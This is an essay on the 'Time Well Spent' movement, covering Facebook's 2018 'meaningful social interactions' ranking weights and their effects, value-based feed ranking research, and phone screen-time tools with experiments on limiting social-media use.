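In 2016 Edelman turned from menus to the organisations that write them. His talk *Is anything worth maximizing?* contrasts simple maximisers, which consider only numbers, with reason-based maximisers, which also consider values. Offered two desserts with different scores, a simple maximiser takes the one with the higher score. Edelman remarks that assigning the scores already settled the choice, so the maximiser bears no responsibility for it. A reason-based maximiser recognises that one dessert suits a person who wants to seize the day and the other suits a person who cares about elegance and fine food, so choosing between them is partly choosing which of these people to be.

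Edelman used YouTube as his example of an organisation that looks only at numbers. People visit it to learn something, to feel connected or to be inspired, but its recommender counts all of these visits as watch time. Edelman argued that people can't trust a service that can't take account of their reasons. One viewer of the talk was struck by Edelman's comparison with his hairdresser, who cares what kind of haircut he wants, so he keeps going back.

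By this standard, Couchsurfing's metric is one that a simple maximiser would use. Ana might rate her stay 0.9 because Marek took her to sing with his choir. The next guest might also rate his stay 0.9, because Marek left him alone in a quiet room near the station. Their scores are identical, but they should get entirely different recommendations next time. A rating is better than a click because it includes the person's judgement, but it doesn't record what they were judging.

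People who discussed the talk on the forum Tildes found it stimulating but had serious doubts. A user called archevel thought the distinction came down to which quantity a company chose to maximise. This is partly right, because a system that has to serve one dessert must rank the options, whatever it knows about elegance. But if the system also records the diner's reasons, she can correct them. She can say that tonight is a celebration and get a different answer immediately, whereas a system that holds only scores would adjust only after her behaviour changed.

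Other commenters worried about who would use the reasons. One, skybrian, took Edelman to be asking for more intrusive data collection, and preferred better search and more customisation so that users could decide for themselves. Another, ICN, said that recommendations were bad because Google made them for advertisers and shareholders, and that more data wouldn't change that. Edelman most needed to answer ICN's objection, because a company that knows someone watches videos out of loneliness can either help her meet people or let advertisers target her, and in 2016 targeted advertising was the established business.

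### The campaign goes public

Harris left Google in 2016 to work full-time on Time Well Spent, by then a non-profit. It planned to use public advocacy, ethical design standards, design education and policy recommendations, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions of two billion …*. The deck had addressed Google's employees, but the campaign was also meant for the public. Stossel told the Garrison Institute that consumers had to demand a different measure while people inside companies examined their designs critically. Stossel also made a spoken-word video, *This Panda Is Dancing*, aimed at the "architects of our digital world". In November, Tom Ashbrook (2016) hosted Harris and Nir Eyal, author of *Hooked: How to Build Habit-Forming Products*, on his radio programme.

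The campaign contained two loosely connected ideas. One was that the main task is to stop products from exploiting attention and causing injury, which can be called the attention-harm framing. The other, which can be called the meaning-provision framing, was that the main task is to build and reward products that help people live by their sources of meaning. Couchsurfing's metric belongs with the second idea, as does Stossel's question of what would happen if social media apps helped people design their ideal social lives. Stossel was vague about what "well" meant. He suggested categories such as health, productivity or happiness, but insisted that "no one decides what's best for you but you".

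Harris increasingly spoke about harm. He gave his Stanford talk on 1 November 2017, as Congress was questioning Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election. He described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which companies first create a habit, then take over people's friendships, then tie their self-worth to a count of followers or likes. He argued that recommendation algorithms make this worse, because a company can use one to win a person's attention as DeepMind had used AlphaGo to win at Go. He said that people who fear a future AI will pursue a badly chosen goal at everyone's expense should notice that the news feed already does.

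Harris's best example is the Snapchat streak, which shows two friends how many days in a row they have messaged each other. He gave two reasons for thinking it unethical. Teenagers don't know that a large team of engineers chose the feature to hook them, and the engineers' goal, daily use, differs from what teenagers want from a friendship. After a while the teenagers adopt that goal and measure the friendship by the streak. A meditation app can use the same counter with less objection, because someone who wants to meditate every day already shares the designers' goal. Checking whether designers and users share a goal is a useful test, but it requires first knowing what the user cares about, so looking only for harm isn't enough.

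An audience member asked how anyone could persuade Snapchat to drop streaks. Harris answered that nobody could while the company's business depended on attention. He proposed going "up a level" to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, which design the devices people use to reach their apps. These companies could build home screens and notifications around what users want on reflection. Governments might act too. In the meantime, people could turn off all machine-generated notifications and pay for software. He pointed out that Vimeo, which had a different business model from YouTube, didn't automatically play the next video. But he had already conceded that even meditation apps need people to form a habit, so paying for software can't remove the problem altogether.

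This was a large change from 2013. In the deck, Harris had told Google that it had "fortunate incentives", because it made money by answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. At Stanford, he listed YouTube among the products that had to capture attention. In *Persuasive Technology & Optimizing for Engagement*, his later written testimony to the US Senate, he said that he had failed to change Google from the inside because companies lacked the right incentive. In July 2017 he was still telling Connecticut Public (2017) that technology companies needed whole groups of philosophers, anthropologists and sociologists to ask what was best for people. If he was right about incentives, those groups would have had little influence.

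The last question at Stanford came from someone who was spending more time on YouTube than before and liking it less. They asked whether a company could record how people felt about a service, not just how long they used it. Couchsurfing had done something like this a decade earlier. Harris said his first TED talk had gone through some such metrics, then immediately returned to the business model, saying that a company that sells attention has to capture it. He may have been right, but by then Couchsurfing's measure, which had given the campaign its favourite example, was no longer central to the campaign.

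### Who coined the phrase?

Edelman says on his home page that he coined "Time Well Spent" for a family of metrics that teams at Facebook, Google and Apple later adopted. The biography in RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman* has almost the same wording, so it adds little independent support. In a Verge article that the Center for Humane Technology's *In the Press* page lists under January 2018, Edelman says that he and Harris coined the phrase together five years earlier, or about 2013. The Psychology of Technology Institute credits Edelman alone and gives the year as 2017, which can't be right because Ashbrook was introducing Harris as co-founder of an organisation with that name in 2016. Fortune's *Tristan Harris* calls it Harris's "signature phrase", which fairly describes who made it famous but leaves open who coined it.

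A joint origin around 2013 fits these accounts best. The idea of measuring good time is older, and Edelman has the stronger claim to it because he was working on it at Couchsurfing under a different name. His Alignment Forum profile describes Time Well Spent as a set of survey-based metrics that led directly to changes in Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store, though this is his own account of his influence. Mark Zuckerberg used the phrase in January 2018 to describe his plans for Facebook, and by August Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* (2018) was complaining that a social movement had become a marketing strategy.

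## Facebook's 2018 News Feed change

In a post on 11 January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, at least at first, but said the time they did spend would be more valuable.

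The change mainly affected the News Feed, the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. His examples included a friend asking for travel recommendations and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses, whose traffic would probably fall. Mosseri also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

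Axios reported that Facebook would stop treating time spent as a measure of success and look at other kinds of engagement, such as comments, instead. Tristan Harris had wanted companies to stop measuring comments and shares too, according to *‘Time well spent’ is shaping up to be tech’s next big debate* (Newton, 2018).

Zuckerberg had a plausible reason for valuing comments over time spent on Facebook. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) quotes him citing research that linked connecting with people on social media to happiness and health, and saying that passively watching videos might not have the same effect. The research was correlational, so the link may exist because people who are already happy write to their friends more. He added that time spent interacting was also more profitable.

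Internal documents that reached reporters in 2021, many through former product manager Frances Haugen, show a more urgent commercial motive for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist later admitted that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

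A company can do something good for commercial reasons, so Facebook's commercial motive doesn't discredit its other motive. But the commercial motive made the new measure harder to check. If Facebook wanted more comments and also counted them as a sign of meaningful interaction, it would see the same rise whether conversations had improved or people had just started arguing.

### Thirty points for a comment

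Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, employees built the first version in little more than a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared.

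The employees also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected how well each type of feedback kept people posting. This is useful to a company that is running short of posts, but the feedback that keeps people posting may not be the feedback they find meaningful.

The final scale for early 2018 gave one point for a like and five for a reshare without text or a reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face. A "significant" comment, with at least five different words or similar units of text, earned 30, as did a significant message or reshare. Metz reports 15 points for accepting an invitation to an event, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

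Suppose Rosa posts a photo of her first home-grown tomatoes, and 60 friends respond. A newspaper posts an article blaming cyclists for traffic jams, and 60 strangers respond. The example assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

| Interaction | Points each | Rosa's tomatoes | Article about cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 45 likes = 45 | 5 likes = 5 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 12 hearts = 60 | 20 angry faces = 100 |
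| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 5 reshares = 25 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 comments = 90 | 30 comments = 900 |
| Total before closeness | | 195 | 1,030 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 195 | 309 |

The article wins comfortably, even though Facebook cuts the points for each comment by 70% because the commenters are strangers. A stranger's comment is worth nine points, as many as nine likes from Rosa's friends. "Your garden looks wonderful this year" and "You cyclists are all complete idiots" are both six words long, so Facebook counts them as equally meaningful before the reduction.

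Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, also complained to Metz that Facebook's account of its surveys didn't mention asking people about the content of posts and comments. She thought the company was trying to capture something very hard to reduce to a metric.

The table simplifies what Facebook did, because the feed ranks posts by predicted interactions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes a system with more than 10,000 variables, in which the average post scored a few hundred points and a few posts could score a billion. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the company had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. The weights still show what Facebook was trying to increase.

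### Edelman's two essays

Later that January, Joe Edelman published two essays on Medium about what Facebook would have to do if it was serious. He thought software could serve people's sense of meaning, but that doing so was "very tricky" and would require profound changes in how companies make it. Newton quotes him as saying these changes would make the switch from websites to mobile phones look easy.

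In the first essay, Edelman argued that social software makes some actions and relationships easier and others harder. If its designers didn't have a user's values in mind, using it can make those values harder to live by. Someone who values honesty may get fewer likes for honest posts on Instagram. Someone who says something brave on Twitter may get many harassing replies. People then act in ways they don't believe in and regret it later.

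People face social pressure offline too, but Edelman thought it was easier to resist there. Teenagers at a school with a dress code, for example, can still express themselves through their shoes, socks and backpacks, while a Facebook user who dislikes how comments work can't change the comment box.

The second essay suggested that designers start with a value their users hold, such as being creative or connecting adventurously, and list settings where people find it easier to live that way, such as camping trips, open-mic nights and writing groups. Designers would then ask which features of those settings help. For example, they might ask whether it is easier to be creative among a few close friends or many distant acquaintances, and whether it helps to see how many followers everyone has.

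Edelman's approach differs from changing the ranking weights. Suppose most of Rosa's tomato plants died, and she values being honest about her failures. Facebook offers her a text box, reaction buttons and an audience of 400 that includes her boss. Raising a comment from 30 points to 40 changes none of this. A designer following Edelman might notice that she talks happily about the dead plants with two neighbours over the fence, and build something small with no public count of likes.

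An employee made a similar argument inside Facebook that May, in a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the employee thought ranking was probably good, since use dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned it off. But the employee argued that good ranking also hides posts from people a user finds dull, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. Friending someone then stops meaning "I care about you" and starts meaning "I might conceivably care about something you share someday", which gives people less reason to share anything personal with their friends on the site. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments, but if the employee was right, Facebook was now giving priority to friendships that its own software had made less meaningful.

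Edelman's procedure is good for generating ideas. It is less helpful when users' values conflict, such as when one person wants to connect adventurously and another wants strangers to leave her alone. It also doesn't measure whether the finished product worked, so Facebook would still need a way to do that. In *Designing social systems*, Belshaw found the second essay too long and indirect, though he thought it made some good points. He felt most of them applied more to networks like Facebook than to Twitter or Mastodon.

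### More comments in a worse feed

Early in 2018 Facebook reported that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg was describing changes from the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos. These changes came before the January announcement, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of MSI or show that Facebook made the sacrifice he had promised.

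Accounts conflict on what happened next. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell as expected, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, MSI had increased both revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both accounts could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but that is only a guess.

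Users were less pleased than the engagement figures suggested. When Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. One part of the change worked, because people found posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the harm from giving extra weight to comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

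The effects also varied by country. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing in more video in 11 countries. A formula built around friendship was a poor fit in Myanmar, where, media scholar Ethan Zuckerman told Metz, people used Facebook more for news than for keeping up with friends.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn about which posts did well in the feed. One of BuzzFeed's biggest successes was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while articles about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But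 a Facebook researcher looked into it and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a divisive subject can attract both, but a publisher who noticed the pattern would have had a reason to post divisive articles.

One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own negativity, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

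The evidence that Facebook made whole societies angrier is weaker. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. But the clashes themselves would have made people angrier. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed.

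### The angry face and the long chain of reshares

The angry emoji became the best-known part of the story. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that from 2017 Facebook had treated emoji reactions as five times more valuable than likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline, because Facebook had given the same weight to all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha". The correction is fair, because Facebook had decided that any strong reaction was a good one and hadn't set out to reward anger.

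Facebook later cut the angry face to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told employees that the value would soon be zero. A planning document from July 2020 shows staff asking the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after the cut to zero, people saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

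A post like the one about cyclists, though, gets most of its points from comments, not angry reactions. If its 20 angry reactions are worth nothing, its score falls only from 309 to 279, still well above the score for Rosa's tomato post.

Other employees focused on reshares. Under a feature called "downstream MSI", a post ranked higher if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Those people might be several reshares away from anyone who knew the post's author. Tests showed that reducing this boost limited the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced it for posts about health and civic matters.

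Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed a similar change for other subjects. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to measure something more important than engagement, but two years later it was protecting the metric from changes that might have improved the feed. Another internal document, about limiting reshares in high-risk countries, lists MSI among the "core growth metrics".

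In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

### How a better feed and a worse feed can both raise engagement

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the regretted evening helps explain how the change could have partly worked and still left people worse off. When the model is applied to posts, a higher $q$ (the chance that a user still wants more) makes a worthwhile session longer and better, while a higher $p$ (the chance of an impulsive move to the next post) makes it longer and worse. A company can't adjust $p$ and $q$ separately, because it can only choose different content, which may change $p$, $q$ and the average worth of a post, $\bar{v}$.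 Kleinberg and colleagues picture the available content as a surface, or "manifold", where moving in one direction raises both engagement and happiness, while moving in another raises engagement and lowers happiness.

Suppose that Facebook can choose between two new feeds. As in the earlier example, $\bar{v}=2$ and the user's alternative is worth $W=1$.

| Invented feed | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Net value |
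|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | +9 |
| More news from close friends | 0.92 | 0.5 | 13.5 | +11.5 |
| More news from close friends, and more arguments | 0.92 | 0.8 | 16.5 | +8.5 |

An engineer comparing session lengths would choose the feed with the arguments, even though it is the worst of the three for the user. Facebook's 2018 results look somewhat similar. People valued the posts from close friends, commented more than they otherwise would have, and said in surveys that the feed had gotten worse.

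The fit is suggestive, but the reported documents contain no estimate of $p$, so nobody can check the explanation directly. Some people also enjoy political arguments and don't regret them, in which case more arguments would raise $\bar{v}$. And the model includes only the user's own welfare, so it leaves out effects on other people, such as a Polish voter who has never opened Facebook but still has to live with a nastier election campaign.

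### Asking whether a post was worth the time

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they think of the posts, which Facebook had been doing since before the MSI change. Zhang and Chen (2016) explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the company asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars, according to how much they had wanted to see them. The feed then began to combine predictions of whether a user would want to see a story and whether she would click, like, comment on or share it.

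In 2019 Facebook added a survey question asking people whether a post was worth their time, which was much closer to the campaign's slogan. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes this survey and a separate one that asked people to list their closest friends.

Facebook can't survey everyone about every post, so it uses the answers it gets to train software that estimates how people who never took the survey would answer. For friendships, engineers looked for patterns associated with being close, such as appearing in the same photos or repeatedly commenting on the same posts. For links, they combined signals from the survey with the type of post, its source and the engagement it had received.

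This improves on counting comments. If people often comment on posts that they later call a waste of time, the model can learn to rank those posts lower. But the estimate still relies partly on engagement, so it may be wrong for people whose behaviour is a poor guide to what they value. The question is also narrow. Rosa may say that a video about pruning was worth her time even if she would much rather have talked to her neighbours.

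Facebook later used surveys more widely while still ranking posts partly by engagement. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, announced tests that asked people which posts inspired them and which topics they wanted to see less of, and said that engagement would remain one of many signals. Facebook's parent company, Meta, includes the "worth your time" surveys in its public explanation of how the feed works. *Friend Bubbles Enhancing Social Discovery on Facebook Reels* (Meta, 2026) describes a newer feature that uses friendships to recommend short videos. The feature combines a survey-based model of closeness with a second model trained on likes, comments and reshares.

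None of these announcements gives figures on whether users were better off. Outside researchers have tried to find out more. Milli and colleagues, for example, explored ranking tweets by stated preference. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration between Meta employees and researchers at several universities, in which volunteers' Facebook feeds respond to their feedback for several months. A trial that long could detect resentment that builds too slowly to show up in a short A/B test, although volunteers may be unusually dissatisfied with their feeds to begin with.

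### Did Edelman's metrics change the rankings?

Edelman's Alignment Forum profile claims that his metrics changed the rankings at Facebook and Apple. Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim about Facebook. Zuckerberg borrowed the campaign's phrase, and a year later Facebook was asking people whether posts were worth their time. But Facebook was already using survey ratings to rank stories in 2016, and none of its announcements from 2016, 2019 or 2021 mentions Edelman. The omission is weak evidence against his claim, since companies rarely credit their critics in product announcements. An internal document or a named employee's account could settle the matter.

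There is even less evidence for the claim about Apple. 9to5Mac describes a worldwide test of App Store search whose main measure was the share of searches that led to at least one download. Apple's researchers were pleased with a rise of 0.24%. This was one test, and another team at Apple may have used a survey at another time. For now, both direct influences on ranking are only Edelman's claims.

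### Feeds ranked by values

Some researchers go beyond asking whether a post was worthwhile and rank posts by the values they express. *Alexandria* (2025) assembles a library of such values. To avoid picking one list for everybody, it draws on general theories from the social sciences and on lists made for social media, including one of 30 values for recommender systems. The social media lists add values such as humour, which theories of basic human values tend to leave out.

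*The Ranking Effect* (2025) reviews several experiments with feed ranking. In one, language models classified posts so that users could re-rank their own feeds in real time along 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness. Another re-ranked feeds to reduce partisan animosity and anti-democratic values. Researchers can often run such experiments through a browser extension, without the platform's permission.

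*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment that re-ranked participants' own Twitter/X feeds by a single basic value and tested whether they could tell the result from the platform's usual feed. Participants did so more often than chance would predict. The experiment used real feeds because people might not pick up the values in unfamiliar tweets, and it used values that mattered to the participants because people may struggle to recognise a value they don't hold.

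The experiment shows that ranking by values can produce a noticeably different feed. It doesn't show whether people live better with that feed, which is much harder to test. Re-ranking also doesn't address most of Edelman's complaint, because he was worried about what people can do on a platform as well as what they read there. If Rosa ranks her feed by honesty, she may see more posts from honest people, but she still has to decide whether to tell 400 acquaintances, including her boss, that most of her tomatoes died.

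## Screen-time limits on phones

In 2018, while Facebook was changing its feed, Apple and Google gave phone owners tools to see how long they used each app and set daily limits. Tristan Harris had called on device makers to do something like this. But his campaign was about whether time on a phone was worth spending, and the new tools measured only how much time people spent.

### What the phones record and block

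Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) describes daily and weekly activity reports, limits on apps, and a scheduled period called Downtime. Google's *Try out Digital Wellbeing to find your own balance with Pixel* describes similar tools.

| | Apple's Screen Time | Google's Digital Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner sees | Minutes in each app and category, notifications received, times they picked up the phone | Time in each app, how often they opened it, notifications received, times they unlocked the phone |
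| Daily limits | A person sets a time for an app or category and gets a warning when it is nearly up | A person sets a timer for an app |
| Evenings | Downtime hides notifications from apps and marks the apps as not allowed | Wind Down silences the phone and fades the screen to grey |

Android Authority (2018) reported that an app's icon would turn grey for the rest of the day once its timer ran out. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction* that most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, let people override a limit immediately. Children, however, have to ask for more time, and parents can read a child's report on their own phone.

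Apple also grouped notifications, much as Harris had proposed in his 2013 slides, and had Siri suggest which ones to silence. Siri again relies on revealed preference, basing its suggestions on which alerts a person acts on, so it would treat someone who can't resist a game's alerts as someone who wants them.

In *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*, the podcaster Kent Bye credits Harris with getting many of these features onto phones. The timing is consistent with his claim, but Apple's announcement doesn't mention Harris and traces the company's work back to the parental controls it introduced in 2008.

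Google describes its goal as "an intentional relationship with technology". Its *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* reported early evidence that timers helped people stick to their goals over 90% of the time and that people who used Wind Down cut their nightly use by 27% on average. These are internal figures about people who chose to use the tools, and they don't measure whether anyone's evenings improved.

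Facebook and Instagram announced their own time trackers that August. Quartz called such changes a "bandaid" because they left Facebook's advertising business alone.

### Less time, or time a person would choose

"Time well spent" can mean spending less time on a phone, or spending it in ways one would choose on reflection. Harris leaned towards the second meaning when he spoke to Bye in July 2019. He said that every driver looks at a car crash, but nobody would conclude that drivers want crashes. He thought people lacked the words to explain why a weekend in the woods with friends differs from seven hours of scrolling through Reddit.

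Suppose Nadia, who lives in Toronto, spends 70 minutes on a video call with her mother in Manila one Sunday. Over dinner with her flatmates that day, she checks her work email 20 times, for half a minute each time, and wishes she could stop. The table compares her Sunday with three others she might have had.

| Nadia's Sunday | Minutes on the phone | Times she picks it up | How she feels about it |
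|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 80 | 21 | Glad she called, annoyed about the email |
| She cuts the call to 30 minutes | 40 | 21 | Sorry about the call, still annoyed |
| She stops checking email | 70 | 1 | Glad |
| She stops checking and talks for 30 minutes longer | 100 | 1 | Happiest of all |

Less use is not always better for Nadia. Cutting the call would halve her total, but she would rather have the last Sunday, when her total goes up by a quarter. The number of times she picks up the phone is a better guide here, and both companies record something like it. But that count would look just as bad if her mother had sent 20 messages from a hospital waiting room.

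Nadia can still get the Sunday she wants by limiting her email app and leaving video calls alone. This works because her good and bad uses happen in different apps. If she called her mother on WhatsApp and also compulsively checked a group chat there, a limit would cut off both.

### What Moment's users said

Moment was an iPhone app for tracking and limiting phone use. According to the Internet Health Report, Moment worked with the Center for Humane Technology to find out which apps left people happy by asking thousands of its users, "Are you happy with your time spent?" Users could answer yes or no for each app.

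In data from February 2018, people who were happy with their time on Facebook spent 18 minutes a day there, while those who were unhappy with it spent 47. Thrive Global reported similar gaps from an earlier survey, with 26 minutes versus 54 on Instagram and 33 versus 74 on YouTube. Quartz found that 61% of Facebook's users were unhappy with their time there in 2017, compared with 4% of Spotify's.

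Moment counted an app as "time well spent" only if its happy users spent longer on it than its unhappy users. No app with at least 1,000 ratings in 2017 passed. But the test has a problem, because Spotify failed it even though 96% of its users were happy with their time. The wording of the question may explain this. Someone who thinks she uses an app too much will probably say she is unhappy with her time on it, even if she enjoys most of it.

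Moment's founder, Kevin Holesh, claimed that each app had a "happiness breaking point". Published estimates for Facebook were 18, 20 or 23 minutes a day. The breaking point appears to be the average time that happy users spend on the app, not a threshold beyond which they become unhappy. If five happy users spend 5, 10, 10, 20 and 45 minutes on Facebook, their average is 18 minutes, but two of them are happy spending longer.

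The sample was also unusual. About 20,000 of Moment's half a million users answered the survey that Thrive Global reported, and all of them had installed an app to track their own phone use, so the survey mostly missed people who never worry about their phones.

Even a representative sample would not establish whether phone use makes people unhappy or unhappy people use their phones more. Our World in Data's *Are Facebook and other social media platforms bad for our well-being?* (2019) describes a long-running survey of 12,672 British teenagers in which heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction later, and lower satisfaction predicted slightly heavier use.

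Newer studies have the same difficulty. In *Problematic smartphone usage in the Austrian general population*, 12.5% of people who used their phones for less than an hour a day had clinically relevant depression, compared with 57.8% of those who used them for more than eight hours. Phone use may not explain this large difference, because someone too depressed to get out of bed may well spend the day on a phone. *Effects of Smartphone Use on Sleep and Mental Health in Young Adults* used an app to log the screen time of 99 poor sleepers and found no significant link with sleep, anxiety or depression, but a study that small could easily have missed a modest one.

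### An experiment with limits

Experiments can separate cause from effect. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested for two components of addiction: habit formation, in which using something today makes a person use it more later, and self-control problems, in which a person plans to cut down and then doesn't.

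To test for habit formation, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group.

In a test of self-control, some participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody had to set one, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which people who expected to stick to their plans would have no reason to do.

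The economists then built a model from these results and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated excess was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A uniform limit of, say, an hour a day would therefore be pointless for some people and far too strict for others.

The effects on wellbeing were much smaller than the effects on use. Paying people to cut down raised an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, but the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The limits raised wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations,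 too little to rule out chance.

These results offer some support for counting minutes, because the larger cut in use came with the larger gain. But the evidence is weak, because there are only two estimates and one is indistinguishable from zero. The economists also estimate that overuse causes a welfare loss of about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion, so someone can use an app too much and still be much better off with it.

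The 31% figure depends on treating the plan a person makes in advance as what she really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar assumption about the reflective self. This assumption seems right for Nadia's email, but a person can plan badly. She might set a strict limit out of guilt and then have a good conversation that runs past it.

The experiment probably overstates what an ordinary phone setting achieves. Researchers helped participants choose limits that matched how much they thought they should use each app, whereas most people rarely use the built-in tools, partly because companies bury them in menus. On the other hand, the experiment took place before short videos had spread to every platform, so self-control problems may be worse now.

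### Blocking the internet and leaving Facebook

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic change in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asking people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while still allowing calls and texts. Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that the preregistered randomised trial had 467 participants. Wellbeing, mental health and sustained attention improved.

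In the trial, 91% of participants improved on at least one of these three outcomes, which is less impressive than it sounds. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%, of participants would improve on at least one by chance. Wellbeing and mental health tend to move together, which would lower the chance figure, but the comparison with a control group is much better evidence than the 91%.

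Only 57% of participants installed the blocking app, and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. People who complied only partly improved less. This doesn't necessarily show that more blocking does more good, since Pamela Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention before the trial began. Participants also knew the study was about smartphones, so some may have expected to feel better.

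The trial doesn't isolate the effect of screen time either. Participants spent more time seeing people in person, exercising and being in nature, and any of these could explain why they felt better. The block would also have stopped Nadia's email and her video calls with her mother.

Other researchers have asked people to leave a particular platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports two large randomised experiments before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control group did so for only the first week. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. According to Business Today (2026), the researchers described the effect as equivalent to roughly 3.8% more people saying they feel happy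 "often" instead of "sometimes". Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for running several tests.

Our World in Data describes an earlier experiment with 2,753 Facebook users that found a similarly small benefit from four weeks off the platform. People who left Facebook also read less news overall, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing fewer upsetting stories rather than from spending less time on the platform.

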